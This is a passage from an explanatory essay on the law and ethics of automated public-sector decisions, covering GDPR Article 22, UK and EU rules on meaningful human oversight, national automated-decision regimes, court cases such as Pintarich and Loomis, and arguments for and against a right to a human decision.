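The SCHUFA case involved two private companies, but its reasoning also applies to governments. Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court used that reasoning in the dispute over the employment service's algorithm for sorting jobseekers, which the service had called a "second opinion". The court held that the algorithm's result could be an automated decision if it largely determined how counsellors treated a jobseeker, and sent the case back to a lower court. The Polish job centre profiles, which clerks changed in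 fewer than one in 100 cases, would probably have raised the same question.

### The proposals to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have replaced people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. It would also have let a company automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it.

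The three exceptions would have stayed almost the same, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. But a court will read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and may read a list of permitted uses more generously. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the ban in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

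The member states' compromise text of May 21, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the right not to be subject to such decisions, but apparently kept the point that a company may automate a decision that a human could have made. That point concerns contracts and would change little for public agencies. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report from June kept most of the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

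None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but talks can't start until Parliament has its own, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until the two sides agree, the original Article 22 still applies.

### Was the involvement meaningful?

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 5, 2026, allow most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that wanted to decide disability benefits automatically would usually need both a law that requires or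 authorises this and a reason of substantial public interest.

Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains what this means in draft guidance updated on March 31, 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the person involved should:

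- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should check every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the remaining decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement either.

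These criteria are strict, and several arrangements in other countries would probably fail them. An Australian aged-care assessor spends time with an older person and fills in a long questionnaire but may not change the resulting funding level. Under the ICO's draft, this is data entry followed by a solely automated decision. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications had more authority, but they could not see what had raised a risk score, so they could hardly have understood the system's logic. Even reviewers who meet all five criteria may miss errors, and the experiments on this are mostly discouraging.

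An agency could also argue that its system makes no decision. The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision when it merely applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. It does when the system uses profiling to evaluate whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much they should get. Programs like Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule to people's income, fall between these two examples. An agency could say that its officials made the decision when they wrote the rule, even though no official looked at the claimant's circumstances.

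Courts have occasionally checked an organisation's claims about its human reviewers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the review was little more than symbolic. Uber had failed to show that the reviewers had a real influence on the outcome. This evidence came out because the drivers sued, which most people who lose a benefit never do.

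British ministers can also change the test, with Parliament's approval, by making regulations on whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. The parallel rules for the police, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, give ministers the same power. A minister could use it to rule out quick approvals or to declare them sufficient.

The police rules also allow human review to replace the person's own safeguards. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would obstruct an investigation, for example, the police may keep the decision secret and deny the suspect a chance to contest it. They must then reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The official who does this is the suspect's only protection, and nobody outside the force may know that there is a decision to check.

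### Could the person have overruled the system?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the design of AI systems as well as how organisations use them. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that agencies use to assess claims for public benefits, predict reoffending or examine asylum applications.

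The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

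The agency using the system has duties too. Under Article 26, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 is the only one of these rules that deals in detail with what the official sees on the screen. But a system could meet its requirements even if its overseers almost never reverse a wrong result, as long as they are able to. The Act sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. It also doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it can allow a human on the loop as well as in the loop.

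The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under the agreement described in SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas, including migration and border control, and from August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts. The member states adopted the change on June 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

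The Commission's reason for the delay is that technical standards should be ready first. This makes some sense, because it is hard to build software that people can "effectively oversee" without a standard that spells out what that means. But agencies won't wait until 2027 to adopt new systems, and the original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply.

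### May a computer take this kind of decision?

Some laws reserve certain kinds of decisions for people. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an agency issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the official would have no discretion and no room for judgment in assessing the facts. For example, a computer may apply a fixed fee to a registered vehicle if a law allows it to, but it may not decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception to a rule.

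A court can check this limit more easily than "meaningful" involvement, because it can read the statute without having to find out how long an official looked at a file. But the limit does not protect people from a harsh rule. When the Dutch tax authority demanded the whole childcare benefit back over one missing payment, it claimed that the law left it no choice. On that reading, officials had no discretion, so Germany's condition would not have stopped the authority from automating the demands. The limit may also encourage a legislature to remove discretion so that an agency can automate, and officials would then lose the power to make exceptions.

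German tax law lets a tax office assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Writing in a special free-text field on the return counts as such a reason. People with unusual circumstances can explain them there, whereas the Polish jobseekers were limited to 22 permitted answers. Tax offices must also send a sufficient random sample of returns to officials for a full check. The sample lets them estimate how many errors the system misses, which they couldn't do if they checked only flagged returns.

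Canada sorts decisions by their effects instead. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire that places each system in one of four impact levels. Level I effects are small, brief and reversible, and level IV effects are very serious and irreversible. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specific points in the process and a person must make the final decision.

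An agency's own answers to the questionnaire can determine whether a person must make the final decision. Some questions cover the system's possible harm, and others cover what the agency does to reduce it, such as consulting experts and testing the data. Level III starts just above 50 percent of the possible points for harm. If the agency earns at least 80 percent of the points for precautions, it may deduct 15 percent from its harm score. A system that scored 55 percent for harm would then fall from level III to level II, and the agency would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The precautions may well improve the system, but they do not make a wrong refusal any less serious for the person who receives it.

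The US government's rules also depend on a decision's effects, but they give agencies more discretion. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, replaced a Biden administration memorandum with M-25-21. Under the new memorandum, AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, among other things, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

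Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the systems that fell short. But the memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement, for example if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to the agency's critical operations, as long as the officer reports the waiver to OMB. The memorandum is an instruction from the White House to the agencies, so someone who never got a human review would generally need another law to sue under. A later administration can also withdraw the memorandum, as this one withdrew its predecessor's.

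None of these rules would have applied to the strike on the school in Minab. M-25-21 excludes national security systems, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, so it may not cover software that only proposes targets to an officer, as Maven does.

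### Does a decision need a mental process?

An Australian tax dispute raised the question of whether something can be a decision if nobody thought about it. In 2014 an officer of the Australian Taxation Office entered some details into a program, which produced a letter from a template. The letter told a taxpayer named Pintarich that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including the interest charge. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office then demanded more interest and said the letter had been a mistake.

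Pintarich argued that the office had decided to waive the remaining interest and was bound by that decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court ruled against him 2–1. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was the outward act, but the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest.

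Here the test helped the government, although it might seem to protect people from unthinking machines. The government escaped a promise because no official had meant to make it. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, argued that the law's idea of a decision should keep up with agencies' growing use of automated systems. He also thought it unfair to let an agency disown what it had plainly told someone. If courts applied the majority's reasoning to every automated letter, a claimant might have no decision to rely on or appeal.

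Australia's parliament has prevented this by law in many areas. Its social security legislation, for example, treats a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department. That preserves the right to appeal, but it also gives the formal final say to someone who has never seen the case.

### Did the official know enough?

An official who takes part in every decision and has full authority to depart from a system's recommendations may still know too little about the system to judge whether to follow them. In English law, the main rule on this comes from a 1976 case about schools. The minister for education wanted to force a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. He believed the council could not select pupils for those schools in time, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not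 found out whether it could select them without the teachers' help. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock explained that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this duty should apply to officials who act on an AI system's recommendations. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, the authority should not only check the facts of the case but also make reasonable inquiries into whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. An authority that relies more heavily on the system needs to know more about it.

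On this view, a welfare office could not defend a refusal just by showing that an official had signed it. The office might have to show that somebody had tested the system on similar claims and knew how often it was wrong. Presumably one good evaluation could cover thousands of cases, so caseworkers would not need statistical training. The duty would also apply whether or not the official's involvement was meaningful, which is its main advantage over the data protection rules.

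The duty is weak because English courts enforce it lightly. Authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so a decision can be lawful even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests a more searching review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the ordinary standard is enough, because an authority that relies on a system cannot decide rationally without information about its reliability. His argument has not yet been tested in the case that matters most, where an agency says its brief inquiries were enough.

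The Court of Appeal has already ruled, though under a different law, that human review did not excuse a police force from finding out whether its software was biased. *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) concerned live facial recognition cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, but the police had never properly investigated whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The force argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted. The court ruled that this check did not fulfil the duty, noting that people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

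An American court set a lower standard for criminal sentencing. Eric Loomis was charged in connection with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin and pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. The judge saw a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis complained that he could not challenge the score because the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that do not depend on the score.

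The court required reports containing a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups of people and not the individual, and that some studies suggest it may wrongly rate minority offenders as high risk more often than other offenders. But judges do not learn from the warning how large any bias might be, so it is unclear what they should do with it.

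The requirement for independent reasons resembles the test for the effective final say, since it implies that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The judge in Loomis said it would have been, but nobody can check this. Judges can sincerely believe that a number did not influence them, and almost any criminal record contains enough facts to justify a harsher or a milder sentence afterwards.

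### How adding a reviewer can remove safeguards

British law gives people specific safeguards when a computer decides alone. Huq points out that these do not apply once there is meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. This is reasonable if the official really decides, but it gives agencies a reason to add an official who has no effect on the decision.

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 automated decisions a month. It tells people about their rights, and 5 percent ask for a human review. At half an hour each, the 1,000 reviews take 500 hours. Having an official look at every case for one minute before the decision goes out would take only 333 hours. If nobody questioned whether that look was meaningful, the agency would no longer have to offer the reviews, and the people most likely to have found an error would lose their right to one.

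Reviewing each file for one minute would probably not satisfy the ICO's draft criteria. In most countries, people can still use the ordinary appeal process to challenge a benefit decision, whether a person or a system made it. However, someone who doesn't know that a system was involved won't know to argue that its data was out of date.

The danger is greatest where a safeguard applies only if no human is involved in the decision. Other rules still apply when an official approves a system's recommendation.

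| Rule | Does it apply if an official approves each recommendation? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the official's role is nominal or the score largely settles the outcome |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Only if the official's involvement is not meaningful |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Yes, because it covers systems that assist officials |
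| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
| English duty to inquire | Yes, if courts accept Huq's argument |

The Canadian and American rules largely avoid the problem because they apply to systems that influence officials as well as to those that replace them. The SCHUFA ruling brings Article 22 closer to this approach. Such rules also burden agencies whose officials use a score sensibly and overrule it when necessary, but they ensure that an agency gains nothing by adding a reviewer who only clicks "approve".

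Where the law does depend on meaningful involvement, somebody has to prove what the official did. A claimant who receives a signed letter can't tell whether the official studied the file for an hour or approved it in seconds. The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. A record of when the official opened the file, what they looked at and whether they ever departed from a recommendation would give a court evidence to examine. In Michigan, a computer log contradicted an employee's sworn statement that she had decided a fraud case herself.

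## Do people have a right to be judged by a human?

Laws on automated decisions mostly assume that people are better off when a human takes part. If a system is more accurate than officials and equally fair, it is less obvious what anyone would lose by letting it decide.

Suppose two benefits offices handle the same 10,000 claims. Officials decide the claims in one office and an AI system decides them in the other, but the decisions match exactly, including the mistakes. If both offices refuse a widow's claim, has the office using AI wronged her in some way that the other hasn't?

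If only results matter, people have no right to be judged by a human. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2024) explains that the American law professor Eugene Volokh takes this view of courts. Volokh would let an AI system replace judges if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those written by human judges. Tasioulas replies that people often have good reason to care how a decision comes about. For example, people have reason to choose their own husband or wife, even if their parents would choose better.

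Comparing the two offices also helps to sort the arguments for a human decider. People who say that officials notice things the data leaves out are predicting that the two offices would make different decisions. Arguments about respect, reasons and responsibility apply even if the decisions match. The argument from refusal concerns what each office would do if the government later gave it an unjust order.

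### Individual justice

According to Green, Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, holds that individual justice requires human judgment. The argument is that people deserve a decision on the merits of their own case. A formula uses only the features someone chose to record, and it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike. But some people differ from the rest of their group in a relevant way that no dataset contains. Only a person looking at the case afresh can discover such a difference, so a person should decide.

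Better accuracy doesn't fully answer this argument. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) points out that designers usually fit and test models on average performance. A model can do well on average and still suit some people very badly. For example, a computer science department that admits graduate students by their previous subject and grades will reject a capable applicant who learned computer science at work. Officials also misjudge people, but they differ in whom they misjudge, while a widely used model can reject the same person everywhere.

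Cen and Raghavan would allow such rules, but argue that whoever applies one should first make sure the person isn't an exception, taking more care when the possible harm is greater. They cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender's character and circumstances. Geddes goes further in *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022), arguing that predictive algorithms are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

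In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) objects that officials generalise too and that an AI system can use evidence about an individual. If a missing fact matters, the agency should add it to the data, which would help everybody in the same position. If the law lists the only facts that count, an unlisted one can't change the outcome.

Defenders of human judgment reply that nobody can list every relevant fact in advance, which is why many laws include a hardship clause. Language models weaken this reply, because they can read a letter about circumstances that no form covers. But the systems tested on Colorado unemployment claims rarely noticed that a necessary fact was missing unless researchers split the work into separate checks. The argument from individual justice therefore depends partly on how well the technology works, and may weaken as it improves.

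It also matters whether the agency is predicting something or blaming someone. Aziz Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past believes it from looking at the screen. Both are probably right, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour.

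In the same way, a profile might show that 90 percent of people like a certain claimant commit fraud, and it would show this even if the claimant were honest. Punishing people on such evidence doesn't deter them, because behaving honestly wouldn't protect them. Huq sees no such problem with using statistics for predictions, as in bail decisions. But to penalise a claimant for fraud, an agency needs evidence about that claimant, such as a payslip. A computer can read a payslip, so this is an argument for better evidence and not necessarily for a human.

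### Respect

Someone who may lose their home might want the decision to be made by a person who understands what that would mean. One argument for this is that the state owes everyone respect as an individual, so before it seriously harms someone, it should consider what the decision means for that person. Only someone who can grasp what is at stake can do this, and a scoring formula can't, so even its correct decisions would lack the consideration the person is owed.

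Cen and Raghavan connect this to dignity as recognition, or respect for what is particular about each person. It requires respectful deliberation, though not a decision in the person's favour. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be ready to handle. They also warn that relying on what can be counted changes the decision itself. A caseworker who set out to judge whether a family is coping may end up counting earlier reports instead.

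Aziz Huq doubts that human decision-makers treat people more respectfully than machines do in practice. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, people have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger, who may judge them in minutes or dislike them. Some would find an impersonal machine less humiliating.

This objection shows that officials often fail to give people the respect they are owed, but not that they owe none. An agency can also give a rushed official more time, but more time won't help a formula understand what eviction is like. Still, a right to a human decider provides very little respect if the official has seven and a half minutes per file. So the right would have to be to a hearing with someone who has time to listen, and people who would rather not face an official should be free to decline it.

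### Reasons

Tasioulas argues that a government should give people reasons for its decisions because people can understand reasons and act on them. The reasons have to justify the decision under the law and be what actually produced it. He argues that a decider that can't provide such reasons falls short even when it gets the right result. He compares a machine-learning system to the slaves' doctor in Plato's *Laws*, who learns by trial and error and prescribes treatment without explaining it. The doctor for free citizens explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

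A machine-learning system can fail this test in several ways. Its designers may not know why it reached a result, or may keep the explanation secret. The explanation may be too technical for the person affected to understand. It may also explain the result without justifying it. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. Another, Lex Machina, predicts the results of American patent cases from details such as the names of the judges and law firms, which wouldn't justify a ruling. Finally, a system such as a language model may offer a good legal justification that had nothing to do with its decision.

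However, people often don't give their true reasons either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none mentioned its position when asked why. Similarly, an official may refuse a claim because of a bad morning but sincerely cite the rules. Aziz Huq adds that the state gives no reasons for many decisions, including police stops and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. He also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which people built in when they chose the system's goals and data.

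Binns and colleagues (2018) argue more modestly in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that we can at least demand reasons from human deciders and hold them accountable. Demanding reasons is useful even if the stated reasons did not actually cause the decision. An official who says that a claim failed because of the applicant's savings has to explain why a neighbour with the same savings succeeded.

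But the same kind of test works on a system, often better than on an official. An auditor can change only the savings figure and run the case again, which nobody can do with an official. When a simple program refuses a claim because the applicant earns €20 more than the limit, the applicant also gets a truer reason than most officials could give. So the argument from reasons is a strong objection to secret or unexplained systems, but it doesn't show that a human has to decide.

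### Responsibility

When the state harms someone, that person should be able to find somebody who answers for it, and an AI system can't do that. Tasioulas argues that a judge commits to following the law and to the decision in the case, and then takes responsibility for it. A litigant can value this even after losing. An AI system can't weigh whether to make such a commitment. Its designers can answer for having built it, but they never considered the litigant's case, and some of the system's decisions will surprise them.

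The danger is that the human in charge has no real power and is there only to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a *moral crumple zone* protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the designers had left out the indicator and the managers had ignored earlier problems with a clogged filter.

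Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

These cases show that responsibility has to come with control, but they don't refute the argument from responsibility. It is fair to hold an official responsible for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. If an agency can't provide these, it would be more honest to hold the person who chose the system responsible than to add a signature from someone who couldn't have changed the result.

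### Mercy and refusal

An official can also take pity on someone and impose less than the full penalty the law allows. A formula can apply rules about mercy, such as a shorter sentence for an offender who repents, but it can't respond to a plea that its designers didn't anticipate. Aziz Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of receiving it is a poor basis for a right. That doesn't seem to follow, since a person could have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to get it, just as a prisoner can petition for a pardon.

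A bigger problem is that officials may be merciful to some people and not to others like them. Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule isn't noise if there are good reasons to depart and officials respond to them reliably. The evidence that officials do this is weak. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the previously binding federal sentencing guidelines advisory. According to Huq, differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps widened too.

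A stronger argument is that people can refuse to carry out unjust laws and orders, as well as make exceptions in hard cases. In 18th-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries who thought this grossly unjust often valued the stolen goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were really worth. An AI system that applied the law as written would have sentenced those thieves to death.

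One argument for keeping people involved is that a government needs many people's cooperation to do something terrible on a large scale. To detain 100,000 people unlawfully, it needs thousands of officials, some of whom may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If an AI system makes the decisions and issues the orders, the government may need only the few people who can change the system's settings. Aziz Huq accepts that human involvement can slow the use of state power. He suggests there might even be an obligation to keep people involved in lethal drone strikes, if this led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort. But he thinks this is a question of how to design institutions and doesn't give each individual a right to be judged by a human.

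People can refuse to apply good laws too. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men later admitted the killing to a magazine. And most officials don't refuse to carry out harmful policies. Robodebt ran for years, and when Sandra Palmen objected to the treatment of Dutch parents, her superiors ignored her. The possibility of refusal is a safeguard with ongoing drawbacks, and it may fail when people need it. It is most valuable where the state can lock people up or kill them.

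### The right to a good machine

Accuracy matters morally too. Suppose that in another pair of offices, officials get 800 of 10,000 claims wrong and a system gets 500 wrong, with errors spread equally between groups. Keeping the officials would mean 300 more wrong decisions. People whose claims were wrongly refused as a result could reasonably ask why they should go without money so that everyone can have a human decide their claim.

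Inconsistent decisions can also wrong people. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent, although the cases had been assigned at random. For a refugee sent home by the stricter judge, having a human decide would do little to make up for this inconsistency.

Aziz Huq concludes that people don't have a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, which courts could enforce. He uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to cover due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy. A claimant could challenge the quality of the system that decided their case, instead of asking an official to reconsider it.

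Huq tests his view on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil publicized. Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it can mislead, because a mistake doesn't by itself prove that the state has wronged someone. Even criminal courts accept that they will convict a few innocent people. He would ask whether the system was bad, and whether letting people appeal to a human would reduce the total number of errors.

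A right to appeal to a human might not reduce the number of wrong decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes an imagined case in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's exam grades and persuade reviewers to raise grades that were correct. The same can happen with benefits. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 240 of those rightly refused. Reviewers reverse 40 of the wrong refusals and 60 of the right ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 120.

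But these errors aren't equally bad. The appeals still do more good than harm if refusing someone in need is more than one and a half times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, and many people would say it is. Huq is right that mistaken payments also have a cost, but counting the errors doesn't settle whether appeals are worthwhile.

His proposal also offers little to Taylor. A system that is right 99 percent of the time may pass every audit and still leave her without a home, and later improvements would come too late to help her. A government could grant both rights, so that auditors examine the system and an official can correct her record.

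Huq, the leading critic of a right to a human decision, would still not use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgments. Sentencing an offender and deciding whether a family's hardship justifies bending a rule both involve such judgments, so he would leave a good deal to officials.

### What do people prefer?

Most people seem to want a human available, though the research mostly predates the widespread use of language models. In a 2023 survey of about 4,000 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 59 percent said that clear procedures for appealing an AI decision to a human would make them more comfortable with AI. People could want this kind of review without wanting officials to make every decision.

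In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans rated legal proceedings as fairer before human judges than before AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to understand, and in some comparisons an AI judge that did so seemed as fair as a human who didn't. People preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, so the preference may weaken when an AI system is shown to be better on both counts.

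People don't always prefer human judgment more strongly when the stakes are higher. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that Dutch adults often rated specific decisions by AI as highly as those by human experts, or higher, including in health and justice. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Americans objected to using automated risk scores in parole decisions. A larger share, 68 percent, objected to personal finance scores based on many kinds of consumer data, even though parole decisions determine whether someone leaves prison.

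Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist quoted by Tasioulas, says that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. In 2018, public pressure led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a highly effective program for finding dangerous water pipes, and far fewer were found once humans made the choices, according to Aziz Huq. The preference for human judgment is hard to defend in that case, because the need to treat people with dignity doesn't apply to pipes.

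Surveys can't establish a right, because a majority might be wrong about what people are owed, and it can change its mind. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually demand that AI make government decisions. But an offender who understands the odds and still wants a human judge is not making a factual mistake, so better accuracy figures give them no reason to reconsider.

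### A human to decide or a human to appeal to?

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that humans should keep the "final say or review" in areas such as criminal justice and access to essential services. An official with the final say has to decide every case before anyone suffers harm, while one who reviews appeals sees only the cases of people who complain. Most of the arguments require only that people can appeal to a human.

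| Argument | Would a human to appeal to be enough? |
|---|---|
| Individual justice | Usually, if the official can consider new facts and undo the harm |
| Respect | For smaller losses, but not before the gravest ones |
| Reasons | Yes, and a system whose reasons people can test may need no human |
| Responsibility | Yes, if the official decides the case afresh and answers for the result |
| Mercy | Yes, if the official may depart from the rule |
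| Refusal | No, because people have to be able to stop an unjust order before it takes effect |

An appeal satisfies these arguments only if the official has the powers in the table. For example, reviewers of Australian aged-care decisions who can only correct factual mistakes can't show mercy or make an exception.

How long someone can safely wait for an appeal also matters. An agency that wrongly refuses a small grant can pay the arrears after an appeal. But an appeal can't give back a month in jail or the weeks a child spent away from home, and someone killed by an air strike can't appeal. In these cases, even the arguments that normally justify only a right to appeal also support having a human decide before the government acts.

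## Does the elected government keep control of what the system aims at?

Even an official who decides every case personally, with plenty of time and full power to overrule the system, may be working from a score that measures the wrong thing. As with Amsterdam's Smart Check, somebody has to choose which outcome the system predicts, which records it learns from, how much weight to give each kind of error, and which groups to compare when checking for unfairness. These choices affect every case, so they are policy decisions even when they look technical. Voters can influence these choices only if the politicians they elected made them or at least know about them.

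### Two targets for one benefit

Suppose a law gives a city money for one-off rent grants "to prevent homelessness among families at risk". The city's analysts could rank applicants by their chance of losing their home without a grant, or by how much a grant would reduce that chance. Three families apply, and the city can afford one grant.

| Family | Chance of homelessness without the grant | Chance with the grant | Reduction |
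|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Brown | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Clark | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

Under the first target, the grant goes to the Adams family, whose debts are so large that one payment hardly helps. Under the second, it goes to the Clarks, who have lost two weeks' wages and only need to get through the month. The two targets rank the families in exactly the opposite order. If the city had 100 families of each kind and 100 grants, using the first target would prevent about five cases of homelessness, and using the second would prevent about 25.

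The second target leaves the families in the most danger with nothing, though it may look better overall. Some legislators may have voted for the grant because of those families. The wording of the law supports either reading. Testing the models can't settle the question, because both could be perfectly accurate.

The system may end up with whichever target is easier to predict. The city's records show who became homeless, but to learn what a grant changes, analysts have to compare similar families with and without one, ideally in a randomised trial. An analyst with a deadline will probably predict risk, and the city will then favour the worst-off families even though nobody decided that it should.

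Agencies sometimes change a system's target themselves, as Allegheny County's human services department did when it stopped using its child protection tool to predict new reports about a family. An elected government can accept designers having this discretion if they answer to a minister who understands the choice. This is harder to accept when the designers work for another organisation.

### When a supplier makes the choice

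The Berkeley scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that American agencies often make policy by buying software. An agency that writes a new regulation normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons. Purchasing rules have other purposes, such as getting a fair price and preventing favouritism. An agency that buys a scoring tool can therefore adopt its built-in target and threshold without anyone noticing that these are policy choices. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking, with expert and public input, and to demand systems whose built-in choices officials can see and challenge.

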